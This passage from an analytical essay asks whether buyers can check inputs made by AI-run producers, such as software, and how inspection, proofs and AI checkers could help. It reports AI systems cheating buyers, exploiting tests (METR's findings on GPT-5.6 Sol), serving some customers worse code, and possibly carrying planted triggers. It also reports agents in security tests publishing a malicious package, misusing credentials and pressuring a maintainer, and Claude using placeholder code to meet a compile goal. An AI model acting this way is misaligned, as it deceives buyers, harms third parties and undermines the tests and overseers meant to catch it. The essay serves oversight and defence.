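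Erlei then recruited people, and about 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer. Most were honest even though they would never meet the buyer again. Without safeguards, 66% of the buyers who faced human sellers chose to trade, compared with 44% to 50% of those who faced AI models that maximized their own earnings. With liability, about 78% traded with either kind of seller.

Prices could also mislead buyers. Under verifiability, AI sellers that had seen data from the human market posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave them a margin of 2 on both products. Buyers reasonably took the equal margins as a sign that the seller had no reason to cheat, and they traded as often as with human sellers. Honest sellers would have left buyers with an average gain of 4. But the AI sellers supplied the standard product every time, even though cheating earned them nothing extra. That product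 worked for half the buyers, so the average gain was 1, less than the 1.6 buyers would have received by staying out.

Businesses may adopt such AI sellers anyway. Without safeguards, four human sellers together earned 3.2, while four AI sellers earned between 5.2 and 10, depending on the data they had seen. Buyers lost more than sellers gained. When Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI, a large majority did.

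Showing buyers the AI's instructions helped. When human sellers could choose the instruction and buyers could see it, 80% of buyers traded without any other safeguard, compared with 66% when the instruction was hidden. The share of buyers who chose a seller with a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. These buyers could rely on the disclosure because Erlei controlled the experiment, whereas a hospital would need some way to confirm that the instruction a supplier published was the one its system followed. Even a genuine instruction does not guarantee good conduct, since the "fair" seller undertreated half the time under verifiability.

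The experiment tested one model, now two years old, which was prompted to act as a participant in a game. Newer models may behave better or worse. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often AI sellers would cheat in real trade, but they show that an AI seller can cheat without being told to and without gaining from it.

### Work that passes the test but misses the need

An AI system can also pass a buyer's acceptance test without doing what the buyer wanted. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. The 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

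The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
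| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating also removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why that estimate is so uncertain. The gap is still informative, because a tester who checked only whether the work passed would have gotten a result at least 24 times as high as one who counted cheating as failure.

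Buyers who choose suppliers by their test results could reward those that fit their work to the test. Suppose supplier A does 80% of its jobs properly and passes another 15% by fitting the work to the test. Supplier B does 88% properly and fits only 2% to the test. A passes 95% of the time and B 90%, so A looks better. But about 16% of A's passing work is bad, compared with about 2% of B's.

This failure has better evidence than the other ways AI-run producers could fail their customers, because METR observed it directly in a leading model. But METR says the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and the evidence comes from a test suite rather than a market. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

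A human supplier that exploits a test usually knows it, as whoever added OSCS to heparin almost certainly did. At an AI-run producer, the managers might see only that the work passed, and sell it in good faith, knowing no more about the fault than their customers do.

### Quality that depends on the customer

Most testing assumes that the supplier gives testers the same quality it gives everyone else. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that this may be wrong for AI-written code. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write code for 50 tasks. It varied only the description of the customer, using 121 wordings, and ran each combination five times.

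The answers had security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no details about the customer, and severe flaws 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although 27.2% is only about 43% higher than 19%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which are also sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, made the code less secure too. Lawfare reports that a Western open-source model produced flawed code 16% of the time without such details.

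CrowdStrike also asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The result looked finished, and a customer who clicked through it would have seen every feature working. It had a sign-up form, a database and an administrator's page, but the model had left out the login controls, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while a site for football fans had milder ones.

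CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. It also used another AI model to judge the answers. A person checked 85 of the judge's scores and found that it identified flawed code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would mostly make a difference between customers harder to detect, but the judge could have created a false difference if it, too, reacted to the sensitive words. One unusual result among 121 wordings could be luck, but luck is less likely to explain significant effects on several related subjects. This is moderate evidence, from one company with a stake in the result, that a widely available model served some customers worse than others.

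CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. If so, DeepSeek may not have known about the problem.

A customer would have trouble detecting this. To distinguish a flaw rate of 19% from one of 27.2% by the usual research standards, a tester would need about 415 programs written with the customer's details and another 415 without them. CrowdStrike sensibly advises companies to test AI systems in the setting where they will use them, because general benchmarks are not enough. But a small clinic that orders one program has little chance of discovering that another customer would have received a better one.

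### Could someone plant a hidden trigger?

Even if the triggers in DeepSeek-R1 were accidental, somebody might try to create one on purpose. AI models learn from large collections of text, including material strangers publish online. An attacker could add examples that pair an unusual phrase with bad code, hoping the model will write bad code whenever a request contains the phrase.

CrowdStrike found its triggers because it could guess which subjects to try. A secret phrase could be as impractical to find by trial and error as the secret number that activates an ordinary backdoor. Examining the model's internals would also be less useful than examining ordinary software, because no line of code checks for the phrase. The model's behavior depends on numerical values, 671 billion of them in DeepSeek-R1.

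CrowdStrike found that training data can carry such a weakness from one model to another. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed largely the same pattern as DeepSeek-R1, and often a stronger one. Nobody appears to have planted the pattern, so this is only indirect evidence that a deliberate attack would work.

A language model usually writes source code, so a reviewer could read any flaw it planted, whereas Thompson's compiler hid its password in the finished program and left the source code clean. A careful reviewer could find the model's flaw without knowing what triggered the model to write it. Buyers who receive only the finished program would not have this chance.

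### When AI agents tampered with other people's software

In 2026, two organizations disclosed that AI agents had tried to insert harmful code into software that others might use. Both cases happened during security tests in which the agents had instructions to break into a fictional target.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used credentials from it to enter more of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake.

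The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the second case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

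AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions differed from those ordinary customers encounter. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Independent information is also limited because AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests.

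Neither agent worked for a supplier, but the incidents matter to suppliers' customers. SC Media lists the Mythos 5 package alongside criminal attacks on software registries. A company that installed the package during that hour would have had the same problem whether a criminal or a misdirected AI agent published it.

### Can the operator explain what its system did?

After a bad delivery, customers usually ask the supplier what went wrong and whether it could happen again. Anthropic had trouble answering either question about its own models, even though it had records of what they did and could rerun the models.

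In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what it believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames reckless behavior and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

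Anthropic looked for the source of this tendency in its training and did not find a definitive cause. Its checks before release had not revealed that such serious behavior was possible. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic can measure this improvement, but without knowing the cause, it has less reason to be confident that the problem will not return in another form.

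Anthropic also had difficulty finding the incidents. Its July search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed one set, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company discovered that incident in August and then searched about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious. If a customer had asked in the spring whether any Claude model had broken into a real company's systems, Anthropic could have said no in good faith and been wrong.

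This is good evidence that an operator may be unable to vouch for its AI, and it is more credible because Anthropic had little reason to publicize its own mistakes. However, it comes from hacking exercises, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. An AI that makes routine products might be easier to understand, but most suppliers would probably rent a model from another company and know less about it than Anthropic knows about Claude.

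### Many suppliers, one model

A buyer who distrusts one supplier can usually try another. In Erlei's human market, about 30% of sellers planned to cheat someone, so the chance that two sellers picked at random both planned to cheat would be about 9%. But given the same instructions and data, every copy of the self-interested AI seller supplied the same product and charged in the same way, so a buyer would have gained nothing by switching between them.

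Competing software companies that used the same model to write their code could likewise end up with products that look different but share a weakness. This is mostly an inference from how identical copies of a model behave in experiments. Real suppliers would give the model different instructions and check its work in different ways. These differences would reduce the number of shared weaknesses, but probably wouldn't help with a flaw that none of the checks could detect.

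Asking suppliers which model they use would help, but may not be enough. The smaller model in CrowdStrike's study started out separate from DeepSeek-R1 and acquired its weakness by training on its answers. Two suppliers could therefore name different models and still have the same weakness.

Shared models would also make some testing cheaper. If a hundred hospitals bought software from suppliers that used the same model, one hospital could pay for the 830 programs needed to check for a difference like the one CrowdStrike found, and the others could use the result. The result would apply only to customers and instructions like those in the test, and only until the suppliers changed models. A buyer that learned from Andon Labs' simulations that Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds would have had to check again when its supplier switched to Opus 5.

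## Could human-run organizations tell when AI-made inputs serve them poorly?

A buyer that has to repeat its tests every time a supplier changes AI models may eventually stop testing. If enough buyers stopped, people could lose much of their influence over what the economy produces, even if no AI system tried to take it.

### How buyers might lose the ability to check

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets and governments mostly serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions that need human workers cannot neglect people's needs for long. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money and bargaining power, and the economy could function without them.

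A similar argument about inputs has six steps:

1. AI-run producers come to make many of the inputs that human-run organizations need.
2. They produce more than people can examine, and much of it is too complex for people to judge.
3. Some of these inputs serve their buyers worse than they appear to.
4. Tests, everyday use and comparisons between suppliers do not reveal the shortfall.
5. Organizations that pay for their own experts lose business to competitors that do not, so fewer of them keep anyone who could find it.
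6. Human-run organizations therefore go on buying inputs that serve them poorly, and gradually lose the ability to find out.

Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to let AI make more of their decisions, including which suppliers to use. They suggest that AI's work may be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and that firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. They also expect firms to spend less on training people for tasks that AI may soon take over.

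But their discussion of the economy covers wages, spending and control, not how a buyer would inspect a product. The claims that inputs would fall short and that buyers would not notice are inferences that extend their argument. METR's finding that a leading model often cheated on its tests gives some support to the first claim. The second depends on how well buyers can check the inputs.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a mild version of disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but make fewer of the decisions that matter, while economic growth hides the change. Similarly, a hospital might buy software that was worse than what AI-run competitors used, but have no reason to complain because it was better than the hospital's old program.

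*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will advance without interruption. If progress stalled for ten years, buyers would have time to learn where AI-made products tend to fail. The argument about inputs also fails if buyers have even one affordable and reliable way to judge what they buy.

### Could people read everything?

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

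The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once under Sumner's supervision. After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

People read code much more slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied hundreds of programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective speed, at which reviewers caught more than half of the defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends staying under 500 lines an hour. In a formal inspection, several people prepare separately and then go through the code together. According to a University of Washington lecture slide,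 *Inspection rate*, inspecting 500 statements this way can take 40 person-hours.

The table shows how long it would take to read Bun at these speeds. The last row treats each line as one statement.

| Speed | Original, 535,496 lines | Rust version, about 780,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour | 1,340 hours | 1,950 hours |
| 200 lines an hour | 2,680 hours | 3,900 hours |
| Formal inspection | 42,800 hours | 62,400 hours |

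If Sumner had read the new code for eight hours a day over the 11 days, at 200 lines an hour, he would have read about 2% of it. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and one minute of output at that speed would have taken him six and a half hours to read.

He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. He compared many passages of the old and new code himself but did not try to read it all. When he noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The tests made more than a million checks on each type of computer, and he confirmed that they were really running.

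The new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked in the old one, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one and uses less memory. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. The software developer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

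Sumner's employer sells the AI he used, so he had a reason to present the project favorably. But he lists the failures in detail, and other people can use the program. The project is good evidence that software can be useful even if nobody has read all of it.

Reading everything would also have been an inefficient way to find the 19 regressions. If reviewers had caught ten in 3,900 hours, they would have spent an average of 390 hours on each. Finding most accidental faults wouldn't justify that much time, but finding a backdoor in a hospital's systems might.

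However, Bun was unusually easy to check. Sumner had a working original for comparison and a very large test suite, and he knew the program in detail because he had written its first version. Anthropic reports that its individual developers used Claude to translate ten code packages in a month, but these were all existing programs. A hospital that orders a new program has no original to compare it with.

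### What reviewers did when they had more to read

At a company that uses AI heavily, people may still review each code change but pay less attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The paper analyzes 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

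After ten months, the company had roughly reached its goal and was labeling about 90% of changes as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
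| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of changes also tripled, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers probably had less time for each change, but these figures do not prove that they were careless, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

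Despite this, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the human reviews may not have been preventing many serious faults, or the faults may not have come to light yet. Developers undo a change only if they notice a problem with it, so this measure would miss a backdoor or a slow loss of performance. The study is therefore reassuring about obvious defects but provides little evidence about hidden ones.

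The same trend appears in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People were usually less likely to review AI-written changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had written the code. This suggests they were paying less attention, although cleaner code would also get fewer comments.

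Reviewers increasingly use AI to understand the code they review. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Most also checked whether AI reviewers' comments were valid. But if the AI leaves something important out of its explanation, a developer who has not read the code may never learn about it.

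### Can experts recognize bad work?

An expert may be able to judge a product without examining every part of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents could not have learned the answers from the internet, so they had to do the research themselves. They completed all the engineering and wrote up their results. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

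Two papers are too few to show how often experts would catch poor work. The reviewers may also have judged the papers harshly because they had already chosen their own ways to answer the same questions. Still, the example suggests an expert can find serious problems in work that looks complete.

These reviewers knew what good work would look like because they had recently done the same research. Few buyers have this advantage. A hospital that has always bought its software may employ nobody who has built such a program, and one that used to write its own will gradually lose this knowledge as its programmers leave.

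Checking may also be a poor way to stay skilled. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that experienced developers are better at evaluating AI's work, but that relying on AI for a long time can erode their skills. An organization might therefore need its experts to do some work without AI, even if this is slower.

### How long would it take to notice a small shortfall?

If nobody can judge a product directly, a buyer can measure how well its own organization performs with it. Large failures are easy to see this way, but small ones can also matter. A firm that keeps 5% of its revenue as profit would lose 40% of that profit if poor inputs cost it another 2% of revenue.

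Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether one scheduling program lets it perform 2% fewer operations a week than another. Weekly totals also vary for other reasons, such as staff illness and emergencies. Let σ be the standard deviation of these totals, δ the difference between the programs, and *n* the number of weekly results for each one. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

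$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

By the usual research standards, δ has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx 2 \times 2.8^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation σ is 10% of the average and the shortfall δ is 2%, the group needs 400 weekly results for each program. Two hospitals, each using one of the programs, would need almost eight years to collect them. Twenty hospitals, ten with each program, could collect them in 40 weeks. Detecting a 1% shortfall would require four times as much data.

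Real comparisons are harder. One bad week at a hospital often follows another, so 40 weeks of results contain less information than 40 independent results would. The hospitals with the new program may also differ from the rest in other ways, unless someone assigns the programs at random. If the producer changes its AI model halfway through, the average may describe neither version well. A group that tested 50 equally good inputs this way could also expect two or three false alarms.

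The group also needs a suitable program for comparison. If the same AI model wrote both programs and gave them the same weakness, the hospitals will find no difference, however long they wait.

Even with detailed records, researchers can disagree about how much AI has helped. Using one method, He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by an average of 14% after they started using AI. Using another method on the same company's data, they estimate about 45%. The lower estimate is statistically weak, and both count completed changes, which may not reflect how useful the changes were.

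Users' opinions of a tool are not a dependable substitute for measuring its effects. For example, He and colleagues cite studies in which early AI coding tools had little or no measurable effect even though developers viewed them favorably. They also cite experiments in which AI made people 21–56% faster at isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced developers 19% slower. These findings can all be correct because the tools and tasks differed, but they show how hard it would be for a manager to guess the effect at one company.

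### What can a mathematical proof guarantee?

For some software, the producer can supply a proof that a computer can check. The producer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It then writes a proof, in a formal language, that the program meets the specification. A separate program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the previous ones.

The buyer does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof or understand the proof itself. An AI system could spend weeks on a proof, and the buyer could check it with software from someone else. That software can be small enough for specialists to examine closely. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input, including the one secret number that activates a backdoor.

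But the buyer still has to know whether the specification describes what it wants. Suppose a specification for a program that sorts patients' names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would meet it, because an empty list counts as sorted. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same names as the input.

Leaving out a requirement is much easier with a complicated product. An infusion pump might come with a proof that it never exceeds the maximum dose, but the proof would also hold for a pump that never delivered any medicine. Someone who understands patient care has to specify when the pump must deliver medicine, what it should do if a tube is blocked, and how quickly it must sound an alarm.

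Claude took advantage of an incomplete instruction during the Bun project. Sumner wanted it to make every part of the translated program compile, meaning that the computer could turn the code into a working program. Claude replaced some functions that would not compile with placeholders that did nothing useful. This brought the code closer to meeting the instruction as Claude interpreted it. Sumner noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

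Specifications can still save a lot of work. If a program has 500,000 lines and its specification has 5,000, a person could read the specification in 25 hours, while reading the program would take 2,500. The saving disappears if an AI-run producer writes a specification that is too long or obscure for the buyer to understand.

Programmers already use a limited kind of automatic proof. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that might use memory after the program has released it, an error that often caused crashes in the old Bun. The check rules out this class of error but does not show that the program does what users want.

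It also has exceptions. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot run all its usual checks, often because the code exchanges data with parts written in other languages. In one such exchange, Claude wrote code that passed the compiler but would have released the same memory twice. An AI reviewer caught the mistake.

A proof covers only what its specification describes, and buyers can receive something else. A proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated it faithfully, which was Thompson's concern. Similarly, a proof that a chip's design is correct does not show that the factory followed it, and no proof about a drug's recipe can show what is in a particular vial.

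### Can one AI system check another?

AI reviewers can read as fast as AI producers write, so a buyer could have one or more of them examine everything. A second reviewer adds protection only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses.

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a share *p* of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is

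$$P_{\text{both}} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, a buyer who pays for the second check will still miss 64% of the faults that got past the first.

More checkers may not solve the problem. Suppose something in a model's training leaves every copy unable to recognize the same 5% of faults. Each copy also misses other faults at random, so it misses 10% in total. Two copies together would miss about 5.3%, and a hundred would still miss 5%. A checker from another company could help unless it had the same weakness.

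Sumner tried to make his reviewers more independent by showing them only the changed code, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. He told them to assume the code was wrong and find out why. They caught many bugs, but the writer and reviewers were all copies of the same model, so they may have shared some blind spots.

The 19 regressions got past the copy of Claude that wrote the code, its AI reviewers and the tests. In one case, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. In another, Claude put a necessary step inside a check that runs only in the developers' version of the program, so the step was missing from the version that users received.

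Sumner does not report how many faults each reviewer missed, so the correlation between their mistakes is unknown. A buyer could estimate it by paying specialists to plant known faults in a program and recording which ones each checker finds. But this would not show how the checkers would do on kinds of faults the specialists had not thought of.

A checker also becomes less reliable if the producer can use it an unlimited number of times. If a checker wrongly approves a bad product 10% of the time, and each decision is independent, a producer that submits ten different bad versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. An AI system that keeps revising its work until it passes could do this without intending to deceive anyone. The buyer can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts or by running a final check that the producer cannot use in advance.

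### Who supplies the inspector?

There is a good case for optimism. Patients have never analyzed their own medicines, and few hospitals have read the code in their infusion pumps. Both rely on regulators, laboratories and specialists, whose help has been valuable despite their failures. If AI makes inspection much cheaper, these institutions could check far more than they do now.

The Bun project suggests how cheap code review by AI could become. Sumner puts the cost of the AI work before the new version was adopted at about $165,000, or 21 cents for each line of the finished program. This covered writing the code, having two AI reviewers examine each change, and fixing the problems. If a human reviewer cost $100 an hour and read 200 lines an hour, reading alone would cost 50 cents a line, or $390,000.

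Since then, Bun's developers have used AI for 11 rounds of security review. They also continuously run a program that feeds unusual inputs into Bun and passes any faults it finds to Claude. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. A person can easily read that many fixes and can confirm each fault by reproducing it.

When a checker finds no faults, buyers have no similar way to tell whether the product is sound or the checker missed something serious. A hospital that cannot judge its software may be equally unable to judge the AI that inspects it, which would make the inspection a credence good too.

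The hospital should also ask who made the inspector. In the Bun project, Anthropic supplied the AI that wrote the code, the AI that reviewed it and the later security reviews, and it employed the engineer in charge. This makes sense for a company improving its own product, but a hospital buying software from an AI-run producer would want an inspector from a company with no stake in the sale, ideally based on an unrelated model.

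An inspection tool is easier to test than most of the products it examines. A group of hospitals could plant 100 faults in a copy of a program and count how many the tool found. If it found 90, its true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. The hospitals could then use the tool on hundreds of programs, which would spread the cost of the test. They would need to keep the planted faults secret so that the tool's maker could not prepare for them.

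The hospitals would also need access to what they inspect. Sumner's AI reviewers could read every line because they worked for the producer. A vendor may refuse to give customers its source code, and an AI checker cannot see inside a sealed vial. Cheaper inspection therefore helps most if buyers can insist on access to code, records and samples before signing a contract.

### How much expertise should a buyer keep?

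Someone at the buying organization has to know what access to ask for, choose the inspector and decide whether the results are believable. Nuclear plant operators have a similar problem because they hire contractors for specialized work. Regulators expect each operator to be an "intelligent customer", which means it must keep enough expertise of its own to specify what it needs, supervise the contractor and judge what it receives. The operator also remains responsible for safety.

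A hospital group that followed this standard would need people who could write or challenge a specification, plant faults to test a checker, and investigate when two checkers disagreed. It would not need enough engineers to rewrite its software. Its staff could also read the riskiest parts of a program. For example, one person could read Bun's 27,000 "unsafe" lines in about 135 hours, although most of the regressions Sumner describes were translation mistakes that could occur anywhere in the code.

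This expertise costs money even when nothing goes wrong. If only one hospital group paid for it, its competitors could charge less, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument about oversight implies. A rule requiring every hospital to pay for it would remove most of this disadvantage. Such a rule would work less well for companies that compete with firms in countries without one.

The regulator would also need to know whether a hospital's experts were competent. It could give them a program with planted faults, let them use their usual AI tools, and see whether they notice when a tool is wrong. The regulator would have to keep some experts of its own to design this test and judge the answers.
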